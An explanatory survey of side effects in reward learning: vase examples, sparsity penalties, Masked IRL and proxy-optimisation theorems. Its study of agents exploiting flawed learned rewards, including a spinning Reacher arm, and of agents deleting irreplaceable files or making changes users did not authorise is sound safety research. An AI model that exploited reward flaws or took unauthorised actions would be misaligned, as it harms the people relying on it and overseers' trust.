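# Reward learning that ignores task-irrelevant features, and indifference to side effects

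## Reward functions, features and side effects

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, learns to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function assigns a number to each situation the agent may bring about. Designers can write this function by hand, or a program can infer it from human data such as demonstrations of the task. Either way, the agent optimises what the function contains and is indifferent to everything else, so it may damage something people value just to save a little time. Researchers call this the problem of side effects and first described it for hand-written rewards. A version of this problem also occurs with learned rewards, because many learning methods deliberately keep only the features that explain the task.

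### States, features and the vase

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. A state s describes the environment at one moment, including where the robot stands, which doors are open, and whether the vase is whole. In each state the agent takes an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state, and the resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

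Much of the work on side effects assumes a reward that is linear in features. A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as the number of broken vases. If f(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and w is a list of weights of the same length, then

r(s) = w·f(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₖfₖ(s).

Each weight is the reward that one unit of its feature adds or removes. The total reward of a trajectory is w multiplied by the sum of the features along it, so two trajectories with the same feature totals earn the same reward, even if they differ in other ways. This simple form is still in use. For example, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses it to teach robot arms.

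*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door, and a vase stands on the shortest route. The reward has a positive weight on being at the door and no weight on broken vases, so the robot takes that route and breaks the vase. With invented numbers, suppose that reaching the door adds 10 to the reward, each step subtracts 1, the direct route takes six steps and the detour takes eight. The total is 4 for the direct route and 2 for the detour, so a one-off penalty of more than 2 for breaking the vase would make the robot take the detour. With no penalty, it would break the vase even if the detour were only one step longer.

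In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, a plain-language account of the same work, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) point out that the robot's model of the room correctly predicts that the vase will break, so better prediction would not save it. They also imagine a robot waiter that gets a reward of 1 for every dish it serves, with a discount that favours speed. Such a robot might track dirt and oil onto the furniture, knock over a cabinet of wine bottles, or keep serving through a power cut. It might also split dishes into smaller ones to serve more of them, but that is a different fault called specification gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the description of the task itself.

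### Side effects and the frame problem

A side effect is a change to the environment that the task did not require. Some side effects are harmless or even welcome, but the literature is mostly about harmful ones. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, define negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. One of their examples is a self-driving car that obeys every traffic rule but drenches pedestrians by not slowing down for puddles. They classify side effects by, among other things, severity, reversibility and whether the agent can observe them. Breaking a vase is irreversible, for example, while a scuffed wall can be repainted. They also note that designers find it hard to foresee side effects that don't interfere with the task.

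Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, use a narrower definition, counting only side effects that would still occur if an oracle supplied the best possible policy for the given reward. This excludes accidents during training. It also excludes one of the cases that Saisubramanian and colleagues include, in which self-driving cars in Boston halted for seagulls because their software lacked the information that edging forward would startle the birds. Breaking the vase still counts as a side effect, since a perfect optimiser breaks it every time.

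Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave the best-known statement of the worry about side effects in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning. In their example, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for knocking it over, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and no one can list every such hazard. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly makes the agent indifferent to the others, and the agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. They suggest that the designer should have formalised something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". They also give a reason to expect side effects to be bad on average: the present state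 of the environment may already reflect human preferences, and a disruption moves away from it.

AI planning researchers had run into this difficulty two decades earlier. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) describe a software robot that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup. They proposed two kinds of constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint forbids the agent from ever making a given condition false, even to carry out its orders. A "restore" constraint asks the agent to put things back afterwards, unless that conflicts with its orders. Their planner could respect such constraints efficiently, but someone still had to write them, and the list would be endless.

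Shah et al. and Amodei et al. both connect this list with the frame problem, which researchers in logic-based AI identified in 1969. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates it with two rules, that painting an object gives it a new colour and that moving an object gives it a new position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. A program can derive from the two rules that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. Adding a rule for every property that an action leaves unchanged would fix this, but M actions and N properties would require almost M × N extra rules. Logicians instead wanted a default assumption, the "common sense law of inertia", that a property stays the same unless there is evidence that it changed. Making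 this precise took years, but the technical problem is now more or less solved.

The parallel is limited because the frame problem concerns prediction, whereas side effects concern value. A program with the law of inertia can infer that the vase will stay whole if nothing hits it, and still have no reason to keep it whole. It lacks a counterpart to that law for value, a cautious default of leaving things unchanged unless there is a reason to change them.

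The law of inertia, the claim that most actions leave most things alone, holds only for a sensible choice of properties. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so turning off the fridge changes an astronomical number of particles. A rule against changing things needs the same sensible choice of properties. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which may count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how the designer represents the state.

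### Task reward and environment reward

Lindner and colleagues split the true reward, which captures what people want, into two parts. The task reward, R_task, covers what the agent should achieve. The environment reward, R_env, covers how it should treat everything else, whatever the task. In Alice's room, the door belongs to R_task and the vase to R_env. The robot that breaks the vase has a correct task reward but an empty environment reward.

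The environment reward is easier to get wrong than the task reward, partly because it has to cover everything that could happen beyond the task. Designers also build an agent for a particular job, so considerations about that job come to mind more readily than others. Shah and colleagues add that the world already satisfies most of our preferences about the environment, so we don't think to state them. Alice, for example, doesn't think to ask for an unbroken vase because she already has one.

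If people have already arranged the environment to suit themselves, the environment reward mostly concerns what not to disturb. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat a penalty on large changes as a coarse approximation of that reward. It is coarse because some changes are harmless or even beneficial.

Measuring only task success hides this second part of the reward. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on eleven language models that handled email, calendars and support tickets. In 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal, the model also made a change the user had not authorised. Excluding the ambiguous requests, the figure was 4.1%.

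### Learning the reward from people

Reward learning looks like a natural remedy. A person who would not think to write "do not break the vase" will still walk round it, and a program that observes this can infer that the vase should not be broken. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the program infers from demonstrations a reward that would make the behaviour sensible. In learning from comparisons, a person sees two trajectories and picks the better one.

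Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that one formula can cover both. They treat the person as choosing an option c from a set C, with a probability that rises exponentially with the reward:

P(c | w, C) = exp(β·R_w(c)) / Σ exp(β·R_w(c′)), with the sum over all options c′ in C.

R_w(c) is the total reward of trajectory c under the weights w. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option. Researchers call this the noisily rational or Boltzmann-rational model. For a demonstration, C contains every trajectory the person could have produced. For a comparison, it contains just two, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes. By Bayes' rule, the belief about the weights after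 observing the choice, P(w | c), is proportional to P(c | w, C)·P(w), where P(w) is the belief before the observation.

With the same invented numbers, β = 1 and only the two routes to choose from, someone who does not care about the vase takes the detour with probability e²/(e² + e⁴), or about 0.12. For someone who would lose 5 by breaking it, the direct route is worth −1 and the probability of the detour is about 0.95. Seeing a person take the detour once therefore multiplies the odds that they mind breaking the vase, rather than being indifferent, by about eight.

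How much a choice reveals about the reward depends on the alternatives. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world containing a rug and a goal. In their example of a comparison, both paths reach the goal, but only one crosses the rug. Choosing the path that avoids the rug rules out every reward that favours walking on it, but gives no information about the goal.

Any error in the model of the person also affects the inferred reward. The formula treats mistakes as random noise, but real mistakes are often systematic. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if the model cannot explain someone's behaviour when the reward is known, inverting it cannot recover the right reward from behaviour alone.

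### Three ways to discard a feature

Discarding irrelevant features keeps a reward learner from mistaking coincidences for preferences when it has only a few demonstrations, which are hard to collect. For example, a robot that has seen a person carry a mug along a curved path past a laptop might otherwise conclude that the person likes curves. Designers can discard features at three points in the system, and in each case a feature such as the state of a vase ends up with no value.

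A learner can keep measuring an irrelevant feature but give it a weight of zero. Merker and colleagues' method comes close to this. In their example, a user teaching a robot to carry a mug of coffee attends to the laptop on the table but not to how close the robot comes to a person. An apple is also on the table. The method sorts the features into well-taught (the laptop), underspecified (the person) and irrelevant (the apple). It keeps what the demonstrations revealed about the laptop, leaves the person's weight open and asks questions about it, and concentrates the apple's weight near zero. A language model estimates how likely each feature is to be irrelevant, and a higher estimate holds the weight closer to zero. In the simulations, the true weight of every irrelevant feature was set to zero, so the experiments could not have detected any harm from ignoring one.

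The designer can also train the reward model to ignore part of the state. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to identify which components of the state matter, given an instruction and a demonstration. The language model outputs a relevance mask, with a 1 for each relevant component and a 0 for each of the others. During training, the method adds random noise to one irrelevant component at a time and penalises the reward model for any change in its output. It needed up to 4.7 times less data than earlier language-based methods. But for the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask keeps only the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop, so training pushes the reward model to ignore the position of a human, which is also part of the state.

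An agent ignores a feature most completely when its internal representation omits it. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) divides what a camera sees into a part that determines the reward and a part that contains no information about it, and gives the policy only the first. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) builds on a formal notion of equivalence, under which two histories of observations and actions are equivalent if, for every action, they give the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group of equivalent histories. A compact representation can merge equivalent histories without hurting performance on the task. The paper's example is a driving agent that needs to track the road and the traffic but not the leaves on nearby trees. But relevance here depends only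 on the reward. If the reward has no term for vases, and shards on the floor do not slow the robot down, then a room with a whole vase and a room with a broken one are equivalent, and the ideal compact representation merges them.

The three cases differ in how easily a later safeguard could restore the feature. A feature with zero weight is still measured, so a designer can give it a new weight or add a separate penalty. An insensitive reward model still receives the full state, so another component can use the information the model ignores. If the representation encodes the two rooms identically, no safeguard that uses only the representation can distinguish them.

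### Where the missing caution could come from

Researchers agree that an agent should not assume it is free to change something just because its reward function has no term for it, but they disagree about what it should do instead. One approach is a general impact penalty, which subtracts reward in proportion to how much the agent changes things and doesn't require knowing which things people value. Another is to learn the missing preferences from what people have preserved, since an intact vase in a busy room is evidence that someone took care of it. A third, which Amodei and colleagues sketched in 2016, is to treat the unlearned weights as unknown instead of zero, with a prior belief that a random change is more likely to be bad than good. The most recent is to rely on the common sense of language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about what people do and do not want broken.

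## How a reward learner comes to give a feature no weight

A reward learner can estimate a feature's weight only from choices in which the options differ in that feature. If the options never differ in it, the data carry no information about the weight, which stays at the value implied by the learner's starting assumptions. Designers also remove weights on purpose, either with a sparsity penalty, which sets weak weights to exactly zero, or with a relevance mask.

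### A feature that never varies

Take two trajectories, A and B, and let d be the list of differences between their feature totals. With β = 1, the comparison model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·d)).

If both trajectories break the same number of vases, the vase entry of d is 0 and the vase weight has no effect on this probability. If that holds for every comparison, the likelihood (the probability of all the observed choices, given the weights) is the same whether the vase weight is −100, 0 or 100, so Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged along the vase-weight direction.

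Suppose a person compares trajectories that differ in how many steps they save, and none of them breaks a vase. Each step saved is worth 1 to this person. The learner starts with independent priors on the step weight and the vase weight, both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. When two trajectories differ by one step, the person prefers the shorter one with probability 0.73. After 100 such comparisons, the estimate of the step weight is typically close to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.23. After 10,000, the standard deviation is about 0.02. The estimate of the vase weight is still 0, with a standard deviation of 5, and more comparisons of this kind won't change either number.

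The agent then finds a shortcut that saves 2 steps but breaks a vase. Under its best estimates, the shortcut is worth 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 more than the longer route, so the agent takes it. This is a mistake if the person's true vase weight is below −2, which has a probability of about 34% under the learner's own distribution. Averaging over the whole distribution would not change the agent's choice. The shortcut's average value is still 2, because the prior makes a person as likely to enjoy broken vases as to mind them. To avoid the shortcut, the agent would need a prior that favors negative vase weights, or a decision rule that penalizes an action for the remaining uncertainty about its value.

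The same thing can happen with demonstrations. In the earlier example, the detour was evidence that the person minds breaking the vase, but only because they could have taken the route through it. If a laboratory clears away everything breakable before recording demonstrations, no available trajectory breaks anything and the likelihood is flat again.

### The prior behind every method

Even when the features do vary, demonstrations rarely single out one reward. The Gradient's 2018 explainer *Learning from humans* points out that every policy is optimal for a reward of zero everywhere, so that reward always fits. Every IRL method needs some way to choose among the rewards that fit. Ramachandran and Amir made the choice explicit by combining a prior with the evidence from an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over rewards. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian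 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that most earlier IRL algorithms fit the same framework, with the algorithm's preference among rewards acting as the prior. A method therefore usually has a prior even if its description never mentions one, and where the likelihood is flat, the prior alone determines the feature's weight.

### Sparsity penalties

The preference for rewards that are mostly zero goes back to the beginning of IRL. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. For an environment with finitely many states, they looked for a reward r that minimises

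−Σ margin(s) + λ·Σ |r(s)|, with both sums over all states s.

The margin at a state is the gap in value between the expert's action and the best alternative, so the first term favours rewards that clearly separate the expert's behaviour from the alternatives. The second term is an L1 penalty, the sum of the rewards' absolute values multiplied by λ. The solution must also make the expert's policy optimal and keep every reward within a fixed bound. According to The Gradient, the penalty encourages a reward that is non-zero in only a few states.

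Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, prove that this formula has a threshold for λ, at or above which a reward of zero everywhere is optimal. They describe a common practice of searching for a λ just below the threshold, which gives the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere. This reward can describe the task well. In a test on a 16 × 16 grid, their recovered reward led to the same action as the true reward in 94% of states. But the experts in such tests care about nothing beyond the task, so the penalty has no environment reward to delete.

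When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the same penalty applies to the weights. Extending the vase example shows how this penalty differs from a normal prior. Suppose a few comparisons do involve a broken vase. Taken alone, they would put the vase weight w at −3, but because there are only a few, the misfit grows slowly as w moves away from −3, as ½ × 0.5 × (w + 3)². The normal prior with standard deviation 5 adds w²/50, and the total is lowest at about −2.8. The agent now goes round the vase, because breaking it would reduce the reward by more than saving the 2 steps would add.

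If an L1 penalty of 2|w| replaces the normal prior, the weight stays at exactly zero and the agent breaks the vase. Moving the weight from zero towards −3 would initially reduce the misfit at a rate of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 but increase the penalty at a rate of 2. With a weaker penalty of 0.2|w|, the weight would settle at −2.6 and the agent would leave the vase intact. If the likelihood is completely flat, any L1 penalty gives a weight of exactly zero.

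A sparsity penalty can remove real evidence as well as noise, depending on how strong the penalty is. Designers often choose the strength that gives the best predictions on held-out data. If broken vases are rare in the held-out comparisons too, deleting the vase weight barely affects prediction accuracy.

*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) applied an L1 penalty to the last layer of reward models built on language models. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher, improved by 0.9% for both models tested. The paper attributes the gain to selecting a small, informative subset of features. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Koltun and Popović get a similar effect by rescaling each feature according to its relevance before fitting a nonlinear reward function.

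### Masked IRL

Unlike an L1 penalty, which treats all features alike, Masked IRL targets the ones that a language model judges irrelevant. Hwang and colleagues tested it on a robot arm that hands over a mug of coffee near a table, a laptop and a human. The state is a list of 19 numbers. Twelve describe the position and rotation of the robot's hand, and the other seven give the positions of the human and the laptop and the height of the table.

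The simulated users care about up to five features: the mug's orientation and its distances from the table, the laptop, the human and the human's face. Each user gives each feature a weight of 1, −1 or 0. That makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or 242 distinct preferences after excluding the one in which every weight is 0.

GPT-4o supplies the relevance mask m for each demonstration. The masking loss is the average over demonstrations of

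Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ)·|r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|,

where s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with random noise between 0 and 1 added to its j-th number. The factor (1 − mⱼ) switches the term off for relevant numbers. Training minimises the ordinary IRL loss plus λ times the masking loss, with λ = 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

If the reward were linear in the 19 numbers, adding noise of size ε to number j would change the reward by wⱼε. Since ε averages ½, the masking loss would average ½|wⱼ| per state for each masked number. This is again an L1 penalty, but it applies only to the weights that the language model has marked as irrelevant. The actual reward model is a neural network, so the loss makes its output less sensitive to a masked input instead of shrinking a single weight.

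The linear case also helps explain one of the main results. Hwang and colleagues compare their method, implicit masking, with explicit masking, which replaces the masked inputs with zeros. With implicit masking, strong evidence in the demonstrations can outweigh the penalty and keep a wrongly masked input in use, whereas explicit masking removes the input however much data there is.

In the experiments, each model was trained on 40 preferences and then fine-tuned on 30 new ones. Models were scored by win rate, the share of trajectory pairs that the learned reward and the true reward rank the same way. Masked IRL did up to 15% better than earlier methods that use language. A model that received the instruction but no mask needed up to 4.7 times as much data as Masked IRL, and explicit masking needed up to 33% more. With perfect masks, both kinds of masking beat the unmasked model. With GPT-4o's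 imperfect masks, explicit masking did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while implicit masking kept its advantage.

The masked models also did better on a real robot arm. Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The researchers used each learned reward to pick the best of a set of test trajectories, then measured how far the choice fell short of the truly best one. The shortfall was 44.8% smaller with GPT-4o's masks than with the unmasked model, and 59.4% smaller with perfect masks.

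### The case for discarding

Learners that keep every feature often give weight to the wrong ones. Suppose that in every comparison, the trajectory that saves more steps also has the robot's wheels turning faster, by the same number of units. The data then determine only the sum of the two weights, which is 1. With equal normal priors, the best estimate is 0.5 for each. A robot that could spin its wheels ten units faster on the spot would gain a reward of 5, the same as for saving five steps with its wheels turning five units faster.

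*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports this kind of failure in simulated robots. The three tasks were touching a target with a robot arm (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. The researchers trained neural-network reward models on 52,326 comparisons, labelled using the true reward, and then trained a policy on each learned reward. The reward models predicted new comparisons well, but the policies mostly failed.

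| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the one trained on the true reward, so poor optimisation does not explain the failures. In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The true reward does not depend on angular velocity, but the two were slightly correlated in the training data, so the learned reward rose slightly with speed. Because the arm spun far faster than anything in the data, this slight increase was enough to produce a large total learned reward.

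Eight of Reacher's thirteen inputs were irrelevant to the true reward. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs step by step, performance improved almost linearly. Adding data helped much less, raising the success rate from 4.0% with 780 comparisons to 5.3% with 7,140 and 10.0% with the full set. These results are the best evidence for discarding features, since a reward model without the velocity input cannot reward spinning.

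Removing the irrelevant inputs did not help in the feeding task, because the error involved the distance between spoon and mouth, which is relevant to the task. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the learned reward favoured a smaller signed distance rather than a smaller absolute one. The robot then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

In another experiment on feeding, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when the researchers hid relevant inputs from the reward model, including those that track the food. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, because its learned reward could not account for the spill. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time with the same limited inputs, so the hidden inputs were needed for the reward, not for controlling the arm. Choosing which features to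 discard therefore requires already knowing which ones matter, which is what reward learning was supposed to determine.

Accidental correlations are a problem even when the labels are perfect. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the true reward directly, which is easier than learning from human choices. In one grid world, an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block, and it covers the block when it gets there. The network learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 if not. The researchers confirmed this by editing images by hand. When they deleted the goal, the output was close to 1, and when they added a second goal, it stayed near 0 even after the agent had reached the first.

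In a similar test on the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward depended mostly on the score display. The reward became much noisier when the display was removed.

A learned reward can be wrong and still produce good behaviour. Michaud and colleagues trained a policy on the faulty goal-block reward in a world with two goals, and it did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. They also explain that it would fail if touching some object removed all goal blocks. The agent would head for that object, because a world without visible goals has the highest learned reward.

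### Zero weight or arbitrary weight

A reward learner is indifferent to whatever its data leave out if it uses a linear reward with a prior centred on zero, a sparsity penalty or a well-trained mask. This is not true in general of neural networks, and most current reward models are neural networks.

Suppose one input to a reward network is 1 if a vase is broken and 0 otherwise, and no vase breaks in the training data. The weights on that input are always multiplied by zero, so they get no gradient and keep their random starting values, unless the designer adds a term that shrinks unused weights. When a vase breaks for the first time, the input becomes 1 and those random values affect the reward. The result may be a bonus or a penalty for breaking vases, depending on the random start.

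In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) observed such arbitrary values in a simple world with two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. An agent trained alongside the reward model mostly stays there, so the data include little from the outside room and leave the reward there largely unconstrained. The reward models gave some outside states spuriously high rewards.

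The researchers then froze the learned reward and trained new agents on it from scratch. Some did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse, some earning almost nothing. Averaging five reward models removed the problem in this environment, because the averages varied less in the outside room and were less likely to contain a large false bonus.

Language reward models also disagree where they have little training data. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models with similar accuracy on data like their training data. They diverged on other data, especially if their base models were pretrained with different random seeds. Two such models picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten small output layers on the same preferences, all using one fixed base model. On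 four standard sets of test prompts, the variance among the ten scores for the same answer averaged more than 4. Neither result concerns side effects directly, but both show that reward models that fit the same preferences can still disagree elsewhere.

Some of this variation is systematic. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that language reward models retain value biases from the model they are built on. One developer had used the same preference data to train reward models on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom".

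The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models on identical data with identical settings. In a run with about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two models narrowed at first but levelled off about a third of the way through training. Mitigating the difference between the Gemma and Llama models took roughly 100,000 preferences or more, and models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both at that point. Pretraining acts as the prior in these systems, and its influence fades slowly even on questions that the preference data cover.

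Arbitrary weights can be worse than zero weights. If breaking a vase has a weight of 0, the agent breaks one only when the vase is in its way. If the weight is +3 and each step still reduces reward by 1, the agent would go up to three steps out of its way to break one. A negative weight would make it avoid breaking vases, but only by luck. If a reward model has many inputs with arbitrary weights, some are likely to add reward for things that don't matter, and an agent that maximises reward will seek those out.

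Masking removes many of these false bonuses because it trains the network on varied values of the masked inputs and penalises any response to them. On the real arm, noise in the irrelevant inputs changed the output of Hwang and colleagues' reward model less than that of the other models. A robot with a well-masked reward has no reason to seek out vases to break, but also none to avoid those in its path.

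### What an instruction leaves out

A mask based on an instruction omits features that matter to the user but aren't covered by the instruction, unless the language model adds them. Hwang and colleagues' prompt asks the model to explain, for each of the 19 numbers, whether the robot needs to pay attention to it given the instruction. Their example instructions concern staying close to the table and keeping the cup upright, and the sample mask has zeros for the positions of the human and the laptop. Someone who gives such an instruction presumably still doesn't want the robot to pour coffee over the person standing next to the table.

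The experiments could not detect this problem. Each simulated user's instruction names the features in their true reward, so if a user doesn't mention the human, that user's true reward gives the human zero weight. By that standard, when the instructions were clear, GPT-4o's masks kept every relevant number (a recall of 1.00), and 79% of the numbers they kept were relevant (a precision of 0.79).

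This scoring method also counts caution as an error. If the instruction is to stay away from the laptop, and the language model keeps the human's position too because the human could be scalded, its precision falls. A designer who tunes the prompt for precision would remove that caution.

The demonstrations may still contain what the instruction leaves out, for example if the person steers the mug round the human without mentioning it. Masked IRL has a step that could detect this. When an instruction is ambiguous, such as "Stay away", GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path and infers what the person was avoiding. Its clarifications were correct 76.4% of the time. They raised the masks' precision from 0.53 to 0.71, but recall did not improve (0.91 before and 0.88 after), so the masks still dropped about one relevant number in eight. The instruction "Stay away from the laptop"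 is not ambiguous, so it does not trigger this step, and the detour round the human has no effect on the mask.

Under an implicit mask, the detour can still affect the reward if the evidence is strong enough to outweigh the penalty. How often that happens is an open question. Researchers could test this by giving a simulated user a strong dislike of having the mug near the human, showing that dislike in the demonstrations but not mentioning it in the instruction, and measuring how close the robot brings the mug to the human.

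## How much harm a missing weight can do

A robot whose reward has no weight on vases has no reason to look for vases to break, so if it is a weak optimiser, the missing weight usually causes little more than an occasional accident. But a strong optimiser searches much harder for extra reward, and the remaining ways to get it often use up something the reward leaves out. For example, if factory output and clean air draw on the same budget, an agent whose reward counts only output can always get a little more output by spending less on clean air.

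In *Of myths and moonshine*, an Edge.org comment replying to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), Stuart Russell (2014) considers a system that optimises over n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which can be very bad if people care about one of those variables. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that giving machines a fixed objective will become untenable in real applications, because people cannot specify objectives completely and correctly.

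### A budget of ten

Suppose a town has 10 units of a resource to divide between output x and air quality y, and neither can be negative. People's true utility is √x + √y, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. An agent starts from (2, 8) and runs the town using a learned reward with a weight of 1 on output and 0 on air quality. The last column of the table shows what happens if people's utility is ln x + ln y instead.

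| Output x | Air quality y | Utility with square roots | Utility with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 3.26 | −2.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | falls without limit |

Output is scarce at first, so the agent's work helps people until the two quantities are equal. By (8, 2) people have lost the whole gain, and at (10, 0) square-root utility is about a quarter lower than at the start. The agent's reward rises by 1 for every unit of output throughout, so the agent can't tell from its reward where to stop.

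When utility is logarithmic, the loss has no limit. Cutting air quality from 0.01 to 0.001 frees only 0.009 units for output but lowers utility by about 2.3, and the next tenfold cut lowers it by another 2.3. The agent makes every such cut because each one increases its reward.

### The theorem

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this result. They describe the world by L features, each with a lowest possible value. People's utility U increases with every feature, but the robot's proxy depends on only J of them, where J < L. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C also increases with every feature. The model's only assumptions about the robot's behavior are that it changes the state gradually and eventually pushes the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

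The first result is that if the state settles, every feature missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise a feature in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not yet be the best one for the proxy.

That outcome is not always a loss. A poor town that starts at (1, 4) has a utility of 3 with square roots, so even (10, 0) is an improvement. The main theorem gives a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the cost constraint and are worth at least u to people must be compact when the features' lower limits are ignored. Compact here means closed and bounded, so moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either unaffordable or worth less than u. Optimising the proxy then brings utility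 down to u or below, provided that some missing feature can fall far enough.

The proof uses the same trade. Among the states with utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy value. From there, the robot can lower a feature missing from the proxy and use the freed resources to raise one the proxy includes. This gives a higher proxy value than any state with utility of at least u, so a robot that pushes the proxy to its limit must end up with utility below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the condition fails, the robot can fully optimise some incomplete proxy without utility eventually staying below every level.

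The town with logarithms meets the condition if its features are a = ln x and b = ln y. Utility is then a + b, the constraint is eᵃ + eᵇ ≤ 10, and b has no lower limit. The town with square roots falls outside the theorem because its utility can never drop below zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender that affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, leaving out diversity and well-being, which is the hardest of the four to measure. The best possible state has 5 of each feature, for a total of 20. If no feature can go below zero, the best state for the proxy has about 7.07 each of ad revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.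 In the simulation, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting value. The same happened with every other pair of features, so choosing a different pair would not have solved the problem.

### The disputed assumption

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper in the PhilSci Archive, Neth accepts the first result but argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong.

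The condition is too weak because it can hold even when proxy optimisation does no harm. In one of Neth's examples, the features are happiness x and beauty y, utility is x + y, neither feature can go below zero, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximising happiness alone leads to a utility of about 4.25, which is a loss for a world that starts at (3, 3) but a gain for one that starts at (2, 2). The condition holds in both cases, but the lower limit of zero restricts how much beauty can be lost. The theorem implies only that the loss would be large if the lower limits were low enough.

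The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit. If utility can't fall below some level, every feasible state is worth at least that much, and the feasible states extend downwards forever once the features' own limits are ignored. But optimising a proxy can clearly hurt people even when utility has a lower limit, as the town example with square roots shows.

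Neth proposes a replacement assumption called Actual Balance, which requires that some missing feature is above its minimum today and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. If this holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The town at (2, 8) satisfies the assumption because the best it can do without clean air is 3.16, below its present 4.24, but the poor town at (1, 4) does not satisfy it. The assumption is close to the reason Amodei and colleagues gave for expecting side effects to be bad, which is that the present state of the world already reflects some of what people want.

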